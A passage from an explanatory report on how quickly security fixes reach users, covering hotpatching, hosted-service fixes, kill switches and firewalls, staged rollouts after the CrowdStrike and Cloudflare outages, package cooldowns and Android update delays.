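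For this reason Microsoft builds its hotpatches on a baseline, a full update that does need a restart. In the months after a baseline, each new hotpatch includes all the changes from the previous ones. If the machine restarts before the next baseline, Windows loads the baseline files and applies the latest hotpatch on top. Microsoft therefore only has to test each hotpatch against one set of files, instead of every combination that users might have. The next baseline replaces those files and the process starts again.

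Windows Server 2003 already supported hotpatching, and Microsoft issued some of its fixes in that form for a while. But *Windows Hotpatching* (2011) reports no known hotpatches after Service Pack 2, and leaves open whether Microsoft had lost faith in the method or found it too much work to test. Microsoft later used hotpatching on the servers behind Azure, its cloud service, before offering it for customers' servers and then for Windows 11.

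### How much time hotpatching saves

In May 2026 Microsoft made hotpatching the default in Windows Autopatch, the service many companies use to manage Windows updates, though administrators can opt out. Tulip's *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default* (2026) reports that companies typically give staff three to five days after an update installs before forcing a restart. A hotpatch removes that wait, and Microsoft's *Windows Autopatch is enabling hotpatch updates by default* (2026) also puts the average saving at three to five days.

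Tulip, who works at Microsoft, also reports on four companies with 30,000 to 70,000 devices each. All four said they now reached 90% of their machines in half the time, without changing their policies. This suggests that the restart had caused a large part of their delay, but the four are not a representative sample because Microsoft chose which customers to ask.

Microsoft has reported a larger improvement on its own staff's machines. It says that with hotpatching, 81% of enrolled devices had each update within 24 hours, 90% within five days and 95% in less than three weeks. Reaching 95% had previously taken up to nine months.

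Removing a wait of three to five days accounts for only a small part of the drop from nine months to three weeks. One likely reason for the rest is that Microsoft was comparing different sets of machines. Only devices with a recent version of Windows 11 could enroll, and at that point Microsoft had enrolled about 120,000 of a planned 450,000. The enrolled devices probably didn't include the older, more neglected machines that are usually patched last.

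Hotpatching also does not apply every month. Microsoft's *Update schedules* sets out a plan to cut required restarts from twelve a year to four, with baselines in January, April, July and October. A saving of three to five days on the other eight monthly updates averages two to just over three days across all twelve.

Microsoft couldn't keep to that plan in 2026. It made the June update an additional baseline, which Microsoft's *Hotpatch-enabled devices will restart after installing the June 2026 Windows update* (2026) describes as periodic maintenance that later hotpatches depend on. The September update also required a restart because some of its fixes changed components that Windows can't update while running, according to Microsoft's *September 08, 2026—Baseline* (2026). With the planned baselines in July and October, four of the first six monthly updates after the change of default required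 a restart. The time saved over those six months therefore averaged only about one to one and a half days per update.

Petri's *Microsoft Temporarily Pauses Reboot-Free Hotpatch Updates* reported that Microsoft expected to resume hotpatch updates in November. Microsoft released a hotpatch for Windows Server 2025 that month, but it could crash servers. Microsoft fixed the problem with another hotpatch, which also required no restart, according to KBY Technologies' *Windows Server 2025 Hotpatch KB5138318 Fixes IPv6 Crash*.

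Larger monthly updates may make unplanned restarts more common, since a single fix that can't be hotpatched is enough to require one. If, for illustration, one Windows fix in a thousand couldn't be hotpatched, an update with 100 fixes would have about a 10% chance of needing a restart, and one with 500 fixes about a 39% chance. Microsoft could reduce these restarts by holding such fixes for the next baseline, but users would then wait longer for them.

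Hotpatching is also limited to eligible business computers (Gonzales, 2026, *Windows 11 Hotpatching Explained*). Microsoft is trying to make other updates less disruptive by grouping them around one restart a month.

### Apple and Chrome

Apple has tried to make restarts less of a problem by releasing small fixes between full system updates. These Background Security Improvements cover parts such as the Safari browser and WebKit, the code Safari uses to display web pages. Apple released the first one to the public on 17 March 2026 to fix a WebKit flaw that could let a malicious website access data from another site.

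TidBITS's *Apple Relaunches Background Security Improvements with WebKit Patch* (2026) reported that the WebKit fix needed a restart, despite being called a background improvement. Apple says that a Mac update affecting only Safari will require restarting only the browser. Several TidBITS readers who had automatic installation turned on still waited days for the fix, in one case almost a week.

Either the user or Apple can remove these updates, which is an important advantage. Apple had reason to want this because in July 2023 an update under an earlier version of the system, Rapid Security Responses, changed Safari's version number in a way that caused problems on Facebook, Instagram and some other websites. Apple withdrew it and issued a corrected one two days later, then released no more for the next two generations of its operating systems. As of August 2026, Apple's *Background Security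 Improvements by date* listed only the March release. Apple has used the system too rarely for it to have shortened Apple's average deployment delay much yet.

In July 2026, Google was still researching dynamic patching, a way to update Chrome while it is running. Chrome runs as several separate programs, called processes. One kind, the renderer, turns a site's code into the page that the user sees, and another handles graphics. Dynamic patching would replace these background processes one after another with updated versions. Google expects this to remove the need for a full restart in most cases, but it gave no release date.

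In the meantime, Google has looked for moments when a restart won't bother anyone. On a Mac, Chrome usually keeps running after the user closes its last window, and since version 150 it has restarted itself then if an update is waiting. Google is also working on saving more of what people have open, so that Chrome can restart at other times without losing their place.

Dynamic patching would probably suit flaws like CVE-2026-85046, because V8 runs inside the renderer. Users could have received that fix without restarting, but they would still have had to wait for Google to release it.

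## Fixes made on the provider's own servers

When people read their email in a browser, the email program runs on the provider's servers, so they don't have to install it. Software that a provider runs for its users in this way is called hosted software. Once the provider puts a fix on its servers, the fix takes effect for everyone, including people who would have ignored an update for months.

Hosting can shrink both terms of T/2 + 1/β. The operator doesn't have to hold fixes for a release date that suits its customers' administrators, which can reduce T, and the deployment delay, 1/β, is only the time the operator takes to update its own machines.

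An operator can replace the faulty code, switch off the feature that contains it, or filter out attacks before they reach it. Only replacing the code removes the flaw. Software companies also use switches and filters to protect programs on machines they don't run.

### Replacing the code

An operator typically replaces the code by starting servers with the new version, sending users' requests to them and shutting down the old ones. Users seldom notice. A page that someone already has open may keep running old code in the browser even after the flaw on the server is fixed.

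A provider can fix software on its own servers this way only if it controls the code. A company that rents out servers can't replace a program that a customer wrote and installed on them.

Microsoft sells Exchange, which handles email, and SharePoint, which stores and shares documents, in two forms that can be compared. Companies can install the software on their own servers or use Exchange Online and SharePoint Online, which Microsoft runs.

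### Exchange in March 2021

On 2 March 2021, a week before Patch Tuesday, Microsoft released patches for several Exchange flaws that attackers were already using. Microsoft's *On-Premises Exchange Server Vulnerabilities Resource Center* (2021) states that Exchange Online was not affected, so its customers had nothing to install. Companies that ran Exchange on their own servers had to find every copy, work out its version and install the right update.

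There were nearly 400,000 such servers on 1 March, according to Microsoft's *Protecting on-premises Exchange Servers against recent attacks* (2021). The later figures in this table come from Microsoft and The Record's *Microsoft*.

| Date in 2021 | Servers still vulnerable | Share of 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | just over 100,000 | about 25% |
| 12 March | about 82,000 | about 21% |
| The following week | 69,500 | about 17% |
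| Three weeks after the patches | about 30,000 | about 8% |

This was very fast for software that customers run themselves. At the 45-day half-life that Nappa and colleagues found for desktop programs, 72% of the servers would still have been vulnerable after three weeks. The attacks were in the news, and Microsoft released patches even for some versions it no longer supported.

These figures probably overstate the patching a little. Some of the 400,000 servers may never have been vulnerable, and Microsoft counted a server as safe if it had only a temporary protection. Microsoft sent out one such protection in an update to its Defender antivirus program, so many administrators didn't have to do anything to get it. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable machines, got a higher count of 86,138 addresses with vulnerable Exchange servers between 16 and 23 March, though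 this includes servers that their owners fixed during that week.

Even fast patching came too late for many companies. In the same scans, Shadowserver found 79,352 web shells, which are scripts that attackers leave on a server to send it commands later. Installing the patch doesn't remove them. Microsoft's *Analyzing attacks taking advantage of the Exchange Server vulnerabilities* (2021) describes a criminal group, Lemon Duck, that broke into a server, deleted other attackers' web shells and blocked one of the flaws to keep rivals out. A scan for that flaw could have counted the compromised server as safe.

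Other owners had stopped updating long before. In October 2021, the security company Rapid7 (2021) found 75,300 copies of Exchange 2010 and 8,648 of Exchange 2007 still running, although Microsoft no longer issued patches for either. It also found that a third of affected servers were vulnerable to ProxyShell, a related attack. A hosted service builds up forgotten copies like these only if its operator neglects them.

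### SharePoint in July 2025

Microsoft's patches of 8 July 2025 only partly fixed two SharePoint flaws. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 7 July or earlier. Attackers then found a way around the patches. *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation*, by the Dutch security company Eye Security, dates the first confirmed wave of break-ins to 17 July.

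Microsoft had no complete patch when it warned its customers on 19 July. It released the missing patches over the next two days, with the one for SharePoint 2016 last. Microsoft said in its *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) that SharePoint Online was not affected.

Microsoft didn't explain why in that guidance, or in its 2021 guidance on Exchange. It may have fixed the hosted versions first, or they may have run different code or had some other protection. We therefore can't tell from these two cases how fast Microsoft patches its own servers, though we can see how much work its hosted customers avoided.

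Companies running SharePoint themselves had to install the patch, replace the server's machine keys and restart the web server. SharePoint uses these secret keys to check that data sent back to it is genuine. Attackers had been stealing them, and someone with the keys could forge such data even after the server was patched.

Eye Security's *SharePoint Attacks* (2025) reports that scans of more than 27,000 SharePoint servers between 18 and 23 July revealed 396 compromised systems, about 1.5% of the servers, in 145 organizations. The number kept rising after the patches came out, either because organizations hadn't installed them or because attackers were already inside.

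Paying someone else to run SharePoint didn't necessarily remove the wait for a patch. ONYPHE's *Massive Exploitation of Microsoft SharePoint Server Following the Disclosure of CVE-2025-53770* found that service providers were running some of the exposed servers for customers. Those customers had to wait for their provider to install Microsoft's patch.

Attacks on SharePoint continued in 2026. In August, Jones (2026) reported the latest in a series of them in *Researchers warn about chained SharePoint sequence*. In September, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies until the 28th to address another exploited flaw and told them to check for signs of a break-in, according to eSecurity Planet's *SharePoint CVE-2026-65660 Exploited as CISA Deadline Hits* (2026).

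### Switching a feature off

Many programs contain flags, which are settings that determine whether a piece of code runs. On a hosted service, the operator can change a flag for everyone at once. Makers of browsers and operating systems can also change flags on users' machines if the program fetches its settings from their servers. This is quicker than shipping a new version because the code for both settings is already on the machine.

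Microsoft uses flags to undo faulty bug fixes in Windows. Vernon (2021) explains in *Known Issue Rollback* that when Microsoft's developers fix an ordinary bug, they keep the old code alongside the new. If the fix causes problems, Microsoft changes a setting on its servers, and each machine goes back to the old code at its next restart.

In April 2020, a Windows update stopped some games from running. Microsoft noticed about a dozen complaints online on 27 April and found the cause by 29 April, when 170,000 machines had the update. That evening it decided to roll back the faulty fix in the update by changing a setting on users' machines. About 22 hours later it had changed the setting on 145 million machines, and by 3 May on 236 million. Most of these machines had not installed the update, so their users never saw the problem.

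Microsoft doesn't use this system for security fixes, because it would keep the old, vulnerable code on the machine with a switch to turn it back on.

Google uses flags against vulnerabilities by turning off the code that contains the flaw. Chrome periodically downloads a settings file through a system called Finch. On 25 June 2025, a Google researcher reported CVE-2025-6554, a flaw in V8 for which an exploit already existed. Google mitigated it the next day with a configuration change for the Stable channel on all platforms (Google, 2025). The patched version came out on 30 June, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Google Chrome security advisory (AV25-385)* (2025). The configuration change gave users some protection four days before they could install the fix.

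Google didn't describe the change. It couldn't have turned off all of V8 without breaking most websites, so the flaw was presumably in a part that Chrome could do without. When the flaw is in something websites need, switching it off disrupts users more. Carattini's *A Security Sheriff's Guide to the Global Permission Kill Switch* describes how Google's staff can make Chrome refuse every website's request for a particular permission, such as access to the user's location. Blocking location requests would stop an attack that relies on them, but map and delivery sites would also lose access to the user's location.

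A switch also reaches some users late or not at all. The permission switch takes effect only when the user restarts Chrome, so the usual delay remains. Companies can block Finch changes or accept only the critical ones, although Google warns in *Manage the Chrome variations framework* that blocking them all could delay security fixes.

If a risky new feature is on by default, Google can't use Finch to turn it off in browsers that block Finch. Google can avoid this by shipping the feature turned off and using Finch to turn it on. The feature then stays off in browsers that block Finch, and Google can turn it off everywhere else, as Google's *What is a Chrome Finch experiment?* (2025) explains.

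### Filtering out attacks

A web application firewall inspects requests on their way to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. It can protect a site whose owner hasn't installed a patch. Hosting companies need these firewalls because they often can't update their customers' code.

Providers used fixes on their own servers in December 2025 to address a flaw in React, a widely used library for building websites. Some React sites let the browser ask the server to run a function. The browser sends the request in a packed form, and React unpacks it on the server. Without logging in, an attacker could send a request that made the server run the attacker's code during unpacking. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10.

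According to *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (React, 2025), a researcher reported the flaw on 29 November, and Meta's security staff confirmed it the next day. By 1 December the React team had a fix and was working with hosting companies to test it and prepare protections. The team published the fix and announced the flaw on 3 December, so some hosting companies had up to two days to write filter rules before attackers could read about the flaw.

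One of them, Vercel, applied its rules automatically to every site it hosted. Kudelski Security's *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components (CVE-2025-55182)* lists the responses of several filtering companies. Akamai had a rule in place on 3 December, and F5 included one in an update dated 4 December. Imperva protected all customers of its hosted filter automatically, but customers who ran the filter on their own machines had to add the rule themselves, so those filters had the same deployment problem as the software they protected.

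Kudelski Security credited Akamai's rule with "full coverage". The React team still told site owners to update immediately and not to depend on their hosts' protections, and Vercel's *Summary of CVE-2025-55182* gave the same advice about the company's own filter. A rule blocks only the requests it recognizes as attacks, and it leaves the vulnerable code in place. An attacker may therefore succeed with a form of the request that the rule doesn't match, or by reaching the server through a route that bypasses the filter.

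Rules for one flaw don't necessarily stop the next one either. On 11 December the React team announced more flaws, which could crash a site or expose its source code. Hosting companies added temporary protections again, and *Denial of Service and Source Code Exposure in React Server Components* (React, 2025) repeated the warning not to depend on them.

Microsoft has offered something similar for customers' own Exchange servers since September 2021. Its Emergency Mitigation service, which is on by default, downloads and applies temporary protections. In May 2026, attackers were exploiting a flaw in Exchange's webmail that Microsoft had not yet patched. According to heise online's *Microsoft Exchange*, servers using the service already had a protection against it. The protection also stopped a simplified version of the webmail from working properly. Neowin's *Exchange Server has a "critical"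 security bug* reported that only customers paying for extended support would get the patch for Exchange 2016 and 2019.

Microsoft advised customers to keep the May protection even after installing the June update. The advice proved useful in December, when attackers were exploiting another flaw that let them read people's email or send messages in their name. *Microsoft Warns of Exploited Exchange Zero-Day* (Arghire, 2026) reported the attacks on December 7. Microsoft again had no patch ready, and Niederste-Berg wrote in *Microsoft Exchange Server* that administrators had to rely on the May protection. Exchange Online was again unaffected.

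The service can't indefinitely replace updates. Since July 2026, servers without a newer Exchange update have kept their old protections but rejected new ones, because they don't recognize the certificate new protections now carry.

### What hosting leaves unsolved

Hosting does not by itself reduce C_priv, which in Rescorla's model is the cost of attacks that begin before the operator knows of a flaw. The operator may notice an attack sooner because it can search the logs of every server, whereas evidence of attacks on software that customers run themselves is scattered among thousands of companies. But an attacker who gets into a hosted service may reach many customers' data at once, and a faulty change can quickly reach every customer.

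Operators also have to wait for their own suppliers. Those running web services built with React needed React's fix before they could repair their code, and if their hosting companies weren't briefed early, they learned of the flaw when it was made public on 3 December.

A website's operator can fix its software without asking visitors to do anything, but some operators are slow to install available fixes, which can leave all their visitors exposed. On 8 December, five days after React's fix came out, the Shadowserver Foundation counted more than 644,000 domains with vulnerable React code, according to SiteGuarding's *Critical React Server Components Vulnerability Exposes Over 644,000 Domains*. The domains shared about 165,000 internet addresses, so there were probably far fewer operators than domains, and some of the sites may have been behind filters.

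Those users have little means of finding out. A company that runs its own Exchange server can look up the version number and run Microsoft's checking script, but an Exchange Online customer can do neither. On 8 December 2026, Microsoft published advisories for two critical flaws in Exchange Online. Torres (2026), in *Microsoft Exchange Online*, found no fixed version listed for either. Customers couldn't have installed one anyway, but without a listed version to check, they had to take Microsoft's word that it had repaired the service.

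## Staged rollouts, and what happens when a fast update is wrong

Systems that deliver fixes quickly also deliver faulty ones quickly, and faulty fixes are fairly common. Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects. Nearly 5% harmed the software, and 7% didn't fully fix the vulnerability.

Testing before release catches some of these faults, but no software maker can reproduce every combination of hardware, settings and other programs that its users have. Many therefore use staged rollouts, releasing an update to a growing share of machines so that faults appear before every machine has it.

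### How a staged rollout works

Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors that delivers pages and filters out attacks. Cloudflare (2026) describes how it updates the software on its own servers. Each team decides in advance which measurements will show that an update is working, how fast the update should spread and what to do if it fails. The new version handles employees' traffic first, then that of a growing percentage of customers, starting with those on the free plan. Engineers often call these groups rings. At each stage an automatic system checks health signals such as error rates. If they cross a set limit, the system halts the rollout and restores the previous version (a rollback).

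A staged rollout works only if the first groups of machines to get the update resemble the later ones and each stage lasts long enough for a fault to appear. The rollback also has to reach the machines that the update broke.

Chrome had a simple form of staging by 2009, when Google's servers told only a proportion of the browsers that checked for updates about a new version. Duebendorfer and Frei describe this proportion as a probability, p, that Google set for each release. If every check is a separate draw, the share of browsers reached after k checks is

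1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 10%, 41% of browsers on computers that were always on would have the update after five checks, which took Chrome about a day. At p = 1%, only 5% would. The update therefore keeps spreading while p stays the same. Google has to set p to zero to stop it, and that doesn't remove the update from browsers that have already installed it.

### Choosing the pace

The harm from a faulty update is roughly

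number of machines × share reached before someone stops the rollout

A slower rollout reduces that share, but it leaves the remaining machines exposed to the flaw for longer.

Suppose a software maker has a million machines to update, and one update in 1,000 disables every machine that installs it. Half of these faults are discovered within six hours and the other half after 36 hours. The maker could update all the machines at once, or 1% of them first and the rest six hours later. It could also take three days, updating 1% of machines on the first day, reaching 10% by the second and 50% by the third, and then updating the rest.

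The three-day plan leaves 990,000 machines exposed on the first day, 900,000 on the second and 500,000 on the third. If attackers break into one exposed machine in 100,000 each day, they get into about 24. A faulty update would reach 10,000 or 100,000 machines before the maker stopped it, depending on how soon the maker found the fault. The average is 55,000, so if one update in 1,000 is faulty, the expected harm is 55 machines, which brings the total to 79. The table shows the total calculated this way for each plan at three rates of attack, treating a disabled machine and a break-in as equally bad.

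| Daily break-ins among exposed machines | Everyone at once | 1% for six hours, then everyone | Three-day plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 508 | 79 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 753 | 2,445 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 2,980 | 23,955 |

The three-day plan is best when attacks are rare, the six-hour plan when they are more common, and updating everyone at once when they are very common. The numbers are invented, and a maker with less reliable updates would have reason to go slower. But a pace that suits an ordinary update can be much too slow for a flaw that attackers are already using. Google planned to release its September 2026 fix for the exploited V8 flaw over days and weeks, which would make sense only if attacks on ordinary users were rare or Google had unusual doubts about the fix.

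### When to install a patch

Administrators face a similar choice when they receive a patch, because they can install it now or wait to see whether it causes other people trouble. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, proposed installing a patch on the first day t when

p_fail(t) × e_recover + e_patch ≤ p_breach(t) × e_breach

Here p_fail is the chance that the patch is bad and nobody has noticed yet, and p_breach is the chance of a break-in if the patch isn't installed. The other terms are the costs of recovering from a bad patch, installing the patch and recovering from a break-in. The chance of an unnoticed fault falls over time while the chance of a break-in rises, so the two sides eventually become equal.

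To estimate how likely a patch was to be faulty, the study examined 136 vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001, of which 112 had patches. Software makers had revised or withdrawn 20 of those patches, or 18%. The median time before a maker announced a problem was 17.5 days, and the longest was 500. Discoveries of new faults dropped off after about 10 days and again after about 30, so the study recommended installing patches at either the 10-day or the 30-day point.

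Beattie and colleagues acknowledged that twenty bad patches were too few to establish those dates. They also had no general figure for p_breach, because it depends on the site.

The paper also says that total risk is lowest where the two curves cross, but this is usually wrong. Waiting another day is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from a bad patch by more than it raises the risk of a break-in. Suppose 18% of patches are bad and half of the remaining bad ones come to light every 17.5 days. The first day of waiting then lowers the risk of installing a bad patch by 0.7 percentage points. If the chance of a break-in is 1% a day and the two kinds of damage are equally severe, the administrator should install the patch immediately rather than wait about 12 days for the curves to cross.

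If 5% of fixes are harmful, which is Li and Paxson's figure, and faults are discovered at the same speed, a break-in risk of 0.2% a day would be enough to justify installing at once. Waiting 10 days is therefore hard to defend for an exposed machine with a flaw that attackers are using, though it may still be sensible for a well-protected one.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. In 2024 CrowdStrike released new versions in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company also sent out small files that told Falcon what suspicious behavior to look for. These detection rules went to everyone at once so that Falcon could respond quickly to new kinds of attack.

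At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rules file that crashed Windows. It withdrew the file at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes the file reached about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million were stuck in a loop of restarts.

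CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of input values. The new rules were meant to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. CrowdStrike had defined this type of rule as having 21 input values, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so Falcon never needed the missing value. One of the new rules required a specific match there, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value and read memory beyond the end of the list. Because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole machine.

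Several checks could have caught this:

- The tool that built Falcon didn't compare the number of values defined with the number supplied.
- The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st position.
- The program that validated new rules assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values.
- Falcon didn't check whether it was reading past the end of the list.

CrowdStrike had stress-tested this type of rule in March and then released four rules without trouble. It relied on that record and on the validator instead of trying the July rules in Falcon itself. Releasing them to even a small first group of machines would probably have revealed the fault within minutes. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the machines and stopped when they crashed, it would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

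Withdrawing the file protected machines that came online later, but it couldn't repair most of those that had already crashed. These machines had saved the bad file to disk, and Falcon's kernel component loads early in startup, so they tended to crash again before they could download a good one. Staff often had to start each machine in recovery mode and delete the file by hand. The number of Windows machines connecting to CrowdStrike didn't return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July.

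CrowdStrike fixed the miscount and added the missing checks. It also began testing every new rule and releasing rules in stages, collecting data at each stage before moving to the next. Customers can now decide when and where rule updates arrive. A customer who delays them is safer from another bad file but slower to detect new attacks.

### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Cloudflare also released its software in stages but sent some data and settings to every server at once. On 18 November 2025, a file sent this way took down much of its network. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the file, which it regenerated every five minutes, listed the traits its software used to tell automated visitors from people. A change to database permissions that morning caused duplicate entries, and the list grew from about 60 traits to more than 200, exceeding the software's limit of 200. The software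 failed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, which is normally the safe way to do it. But this meant each new file could be good or bad, depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, happened to go down too. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers' traffic began to fail, but Cloudflare didn't stop distributing the files until 14:24. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Cloudflare later said the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, though by its original timeline it lasted about three hours.

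The outage of 5 December began with an attempt to protect customers from the React flaw. According to Cloudflare (2025), its web application firewall examined only the first 128 kilobytes of a request, and engineers wanted to raise this limit to one megabyte. They rolled out the increase gradually and noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they switched it off with a system that changes settings on every server within seconds.

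The switch triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and some of Cloudflare's older servers began returning errors. Cloudflare had used this kind of switch before, but never on a rule that runs other rules. The change took a minute to reach the whole network and was everywhere by 08:48. Cloudflare's alerts were fast, and it declared an incident at 08:50, but no alert could have limited the spread of such a fast change. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

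After the November outage, Cloudflare promised to stop single changes from causing such widespread failures. It hadn't finished that work by 5 December, and completed it in April 2026. Most changes to settings now go out in stages, with health checks and automatic rollback. A server that receives a file it can't read now keeps using the last good one, a safeguard that would have prevented most of the damage in November.

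Staging makes each update take longer to reach everyone, but it doesn't have to reduce how often developers release, because the next rollout can start before the last one finishes. In one week of April 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 rollouts of the system that runs customers' programs, many of them overlapping.

Cloudflare acknowledged that a change made as part of its safety work caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Engineers had been automating the removal of customers' internet addresses from the company's network, a task staff had done by hand.

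### Hijacked updates

An attacker who takes over an update system can use it to install malicious code on the machines of people who trust that system. In June 2017 attackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to release the NotPetya malware. NotPetya spread through company networks using stolen passwords and the exploit that WannaCry had used six weeks earlier. It made computers unusable at companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk.

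In 2020 attackers hid a backdoor in updates for Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. They added it before SolarWinds signed the updates, so the digital signatures that customers' machines checked were genuine. Up to 18,000 customers installed the affected versions, though the attackers went on to break into the systems of far fewer.

A staged rollout offers little protection against such an attack, because a machine with a well-made backdoor keeps working, so its health signals look normal. The Orion backdoor also stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation. The affected updates began going out in March 2020, and the attack didn't become public until December.

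### Waiting periods for open-source packages

Most programs include packages, which are pieces of code that other developers publish in public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. An attacker who steals a publisher's password can upload a malicious version, and automated tools may add it to thousands of projects within hours.

In November 2025 the developer William Woodruff argued that projects should wait before installing new versions. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that he examined ten prominent attacks, and that in eight of them the attackers had less than a week before someone caught them. Woodruff estimated that a seven-day wait, or "cooldown", would cut exposure by 80–90%. His estimate is probably too optimistic, because his sample could include only detected attacks. One of the ten, a backdoor in the compression tool XZ, went unnoticed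 for about five weeks.

More attacks followed in 2026. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* attributes many of those between March and June to a single campaign, whose targets included the popular JavaScript package axios. According to Datadog Security Labs, even a one-day wait would have blocked the malicious axios versions. The JavaScript tools pnpm and Yarn had added waiting periods in September 2025, and npm added one in February 2026. Nesbitt's *Package Manager Trends* (2026) reports that many other tools had them by September 2026.

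A waiting period fails if the developer's tool doesn't enforce it. In May 2026 a contributor to the Nx project installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. The project had set a seven-day wait, but the contributor's version of pnpm was too old to recognize the setting and ignored it. Credentials stolen through the package helped attackers release a malicious Nx extension a week later, according to *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026). Newer versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error when they find a setting they don't recognize.

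Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait to update rely on others to install a bad version and get hacked. Beattie and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem in a 2002 footnote, saying that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it.

Woodruff replied that people who wait are mostly relying on security companies, which scan new packages and get publicity for finding malicious ones. Brockmeier (2026) describes both positions in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*. Woodruff's answer seems mostly right for malicious code, because a scanner can examine a package before anyone has installed it. It works less well for ordinary bugs, many of which appear only when people use the software.

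Paterson would rather have the registry hold every new version for a few days before distributing it. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its "testing" edition. Such a queue would have protected the Nx contributor even with the old tool, and would give publishers time to notice a release they hadn't made. Woodruff agreed that a queue would be better but doubted that registries could easily take instant publishing away from developers used to it.

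Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026). This prevents an attacker from getting around a waiting period by adding a malicious file to a version old enough to have already passed it.

The main drawback of waiting is that it delays the fixes for vulnerabilities that some new versions contain. Willison (2025) points out that every hour of delay gives attackers another hour to exploit the flaw, and he recommends watching for security advisories, the public notices that describe a flaw and its fix. Some tools now do this automatically. In *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), GitHub announced a default three-day wait in Dependabot, which proposes package updates to developers, but exempted security updates.

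An attacker could also exploit an exemption for urgent fixes by labeling a malicious release as an urgent fix. Some of Brockmeier's readers suggested requiring a public vulnerability report before a release could skip the wait, which would draw attention that an attacker would rather avoid. Another reader replied that anyone can file such a report. The exemption doesn't help when a maintainer publishes a fix without an advisory. Dependabot then treats the fix as an ordinary update and holds it for three days, although the changed code is already public.

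## Devices that updates reach late or never

A staged rollout or a waiting period deliberately delays a fix by hours or days. On many phones, routers, factory controllers and medical devices, the delay lasts months or years, for two unrelated reasons. Updates for phones and routers depend on several separate firms, and often none of them is responsible for getting a fix to the owner. Owners of industrial and medical equipment may have a fix but put off installing it because stopping the equipment is expensive or dangerous.

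### How a fix reaches an Android phone

When a chip maker fixes a flaw in a phone's modem software, for example, each phone maker adds the fix to its own version of Android for every model it still supports and tests the result. In some regions, the mobile network operator must also approve the update before owners can install it. A fix for Android itself goes through the same steps after Google releases it, and a fix for an open-source component has to reach Google first.

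Chip makers have more testing to do than browser makers. They may have to test a fix on hundreds of phone models and have the radio certified again. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024) found that Qualcomm and Samsung produced patches within 90 days on average, compared with 80 days or less for Firefox and Chrome. Both figures are upper limits, so they don't show how much time the extra work adds.

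The wait between a supplier's fix and Google's announcement used to be much longer. Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues (2019), in *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?*, studied the Android security bulletins, where Google lists fixed flaws, from August 2015 to January 2019. Qualcomm's fixes took an average of 307.8 days to appear in a bulletin, and fixes from Linux, whose kernel is the core of Android, took an average of 324.9 days.

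Google can't send most fixes to other companies' phones. According to Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025), it gives phone makers a private version of each security bulletin about 30 days before the public one, so that they can prepare their updates before attackers can read the fixes. Some makers still can't keep up, and many promise monthly updates only for their expensive models. Cheaper phones may get an update every two or three months.

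*A Device Centric Analysis of Android Security Updates* also found that delays depended on whether the maker had assigned a phone to monthly, quarterly or twice-yearly support. Very cheap phones tend to have the worst update support. *Security Evaluation of Android apps in budget African Mobile Devices* (2025), which examined seven models costing under $100, notes that phones with Android's lightweight Go edition typically get fewer updates and lose support sooner.

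Phones that companies buy for their staff do better. Microsoft looked at the 100 Android models most often enrolled in Intune, its service for managing company devices. Most had a security update available in the month of Google's bulletin or the month after. But companies choose phones partly for their support, and an available update may not have been installed.

### Six months without leaving Google

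Google's own phones also get some fixes late, so a long chain of firms doesn't explain all of the delay. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) traced 17 flaws in the Linux kernel that an ordinary Android app could use to take full control of the system. After Linux published a fix, it took a median of 21.5 days to reach Google's versions of the kernel and a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones.

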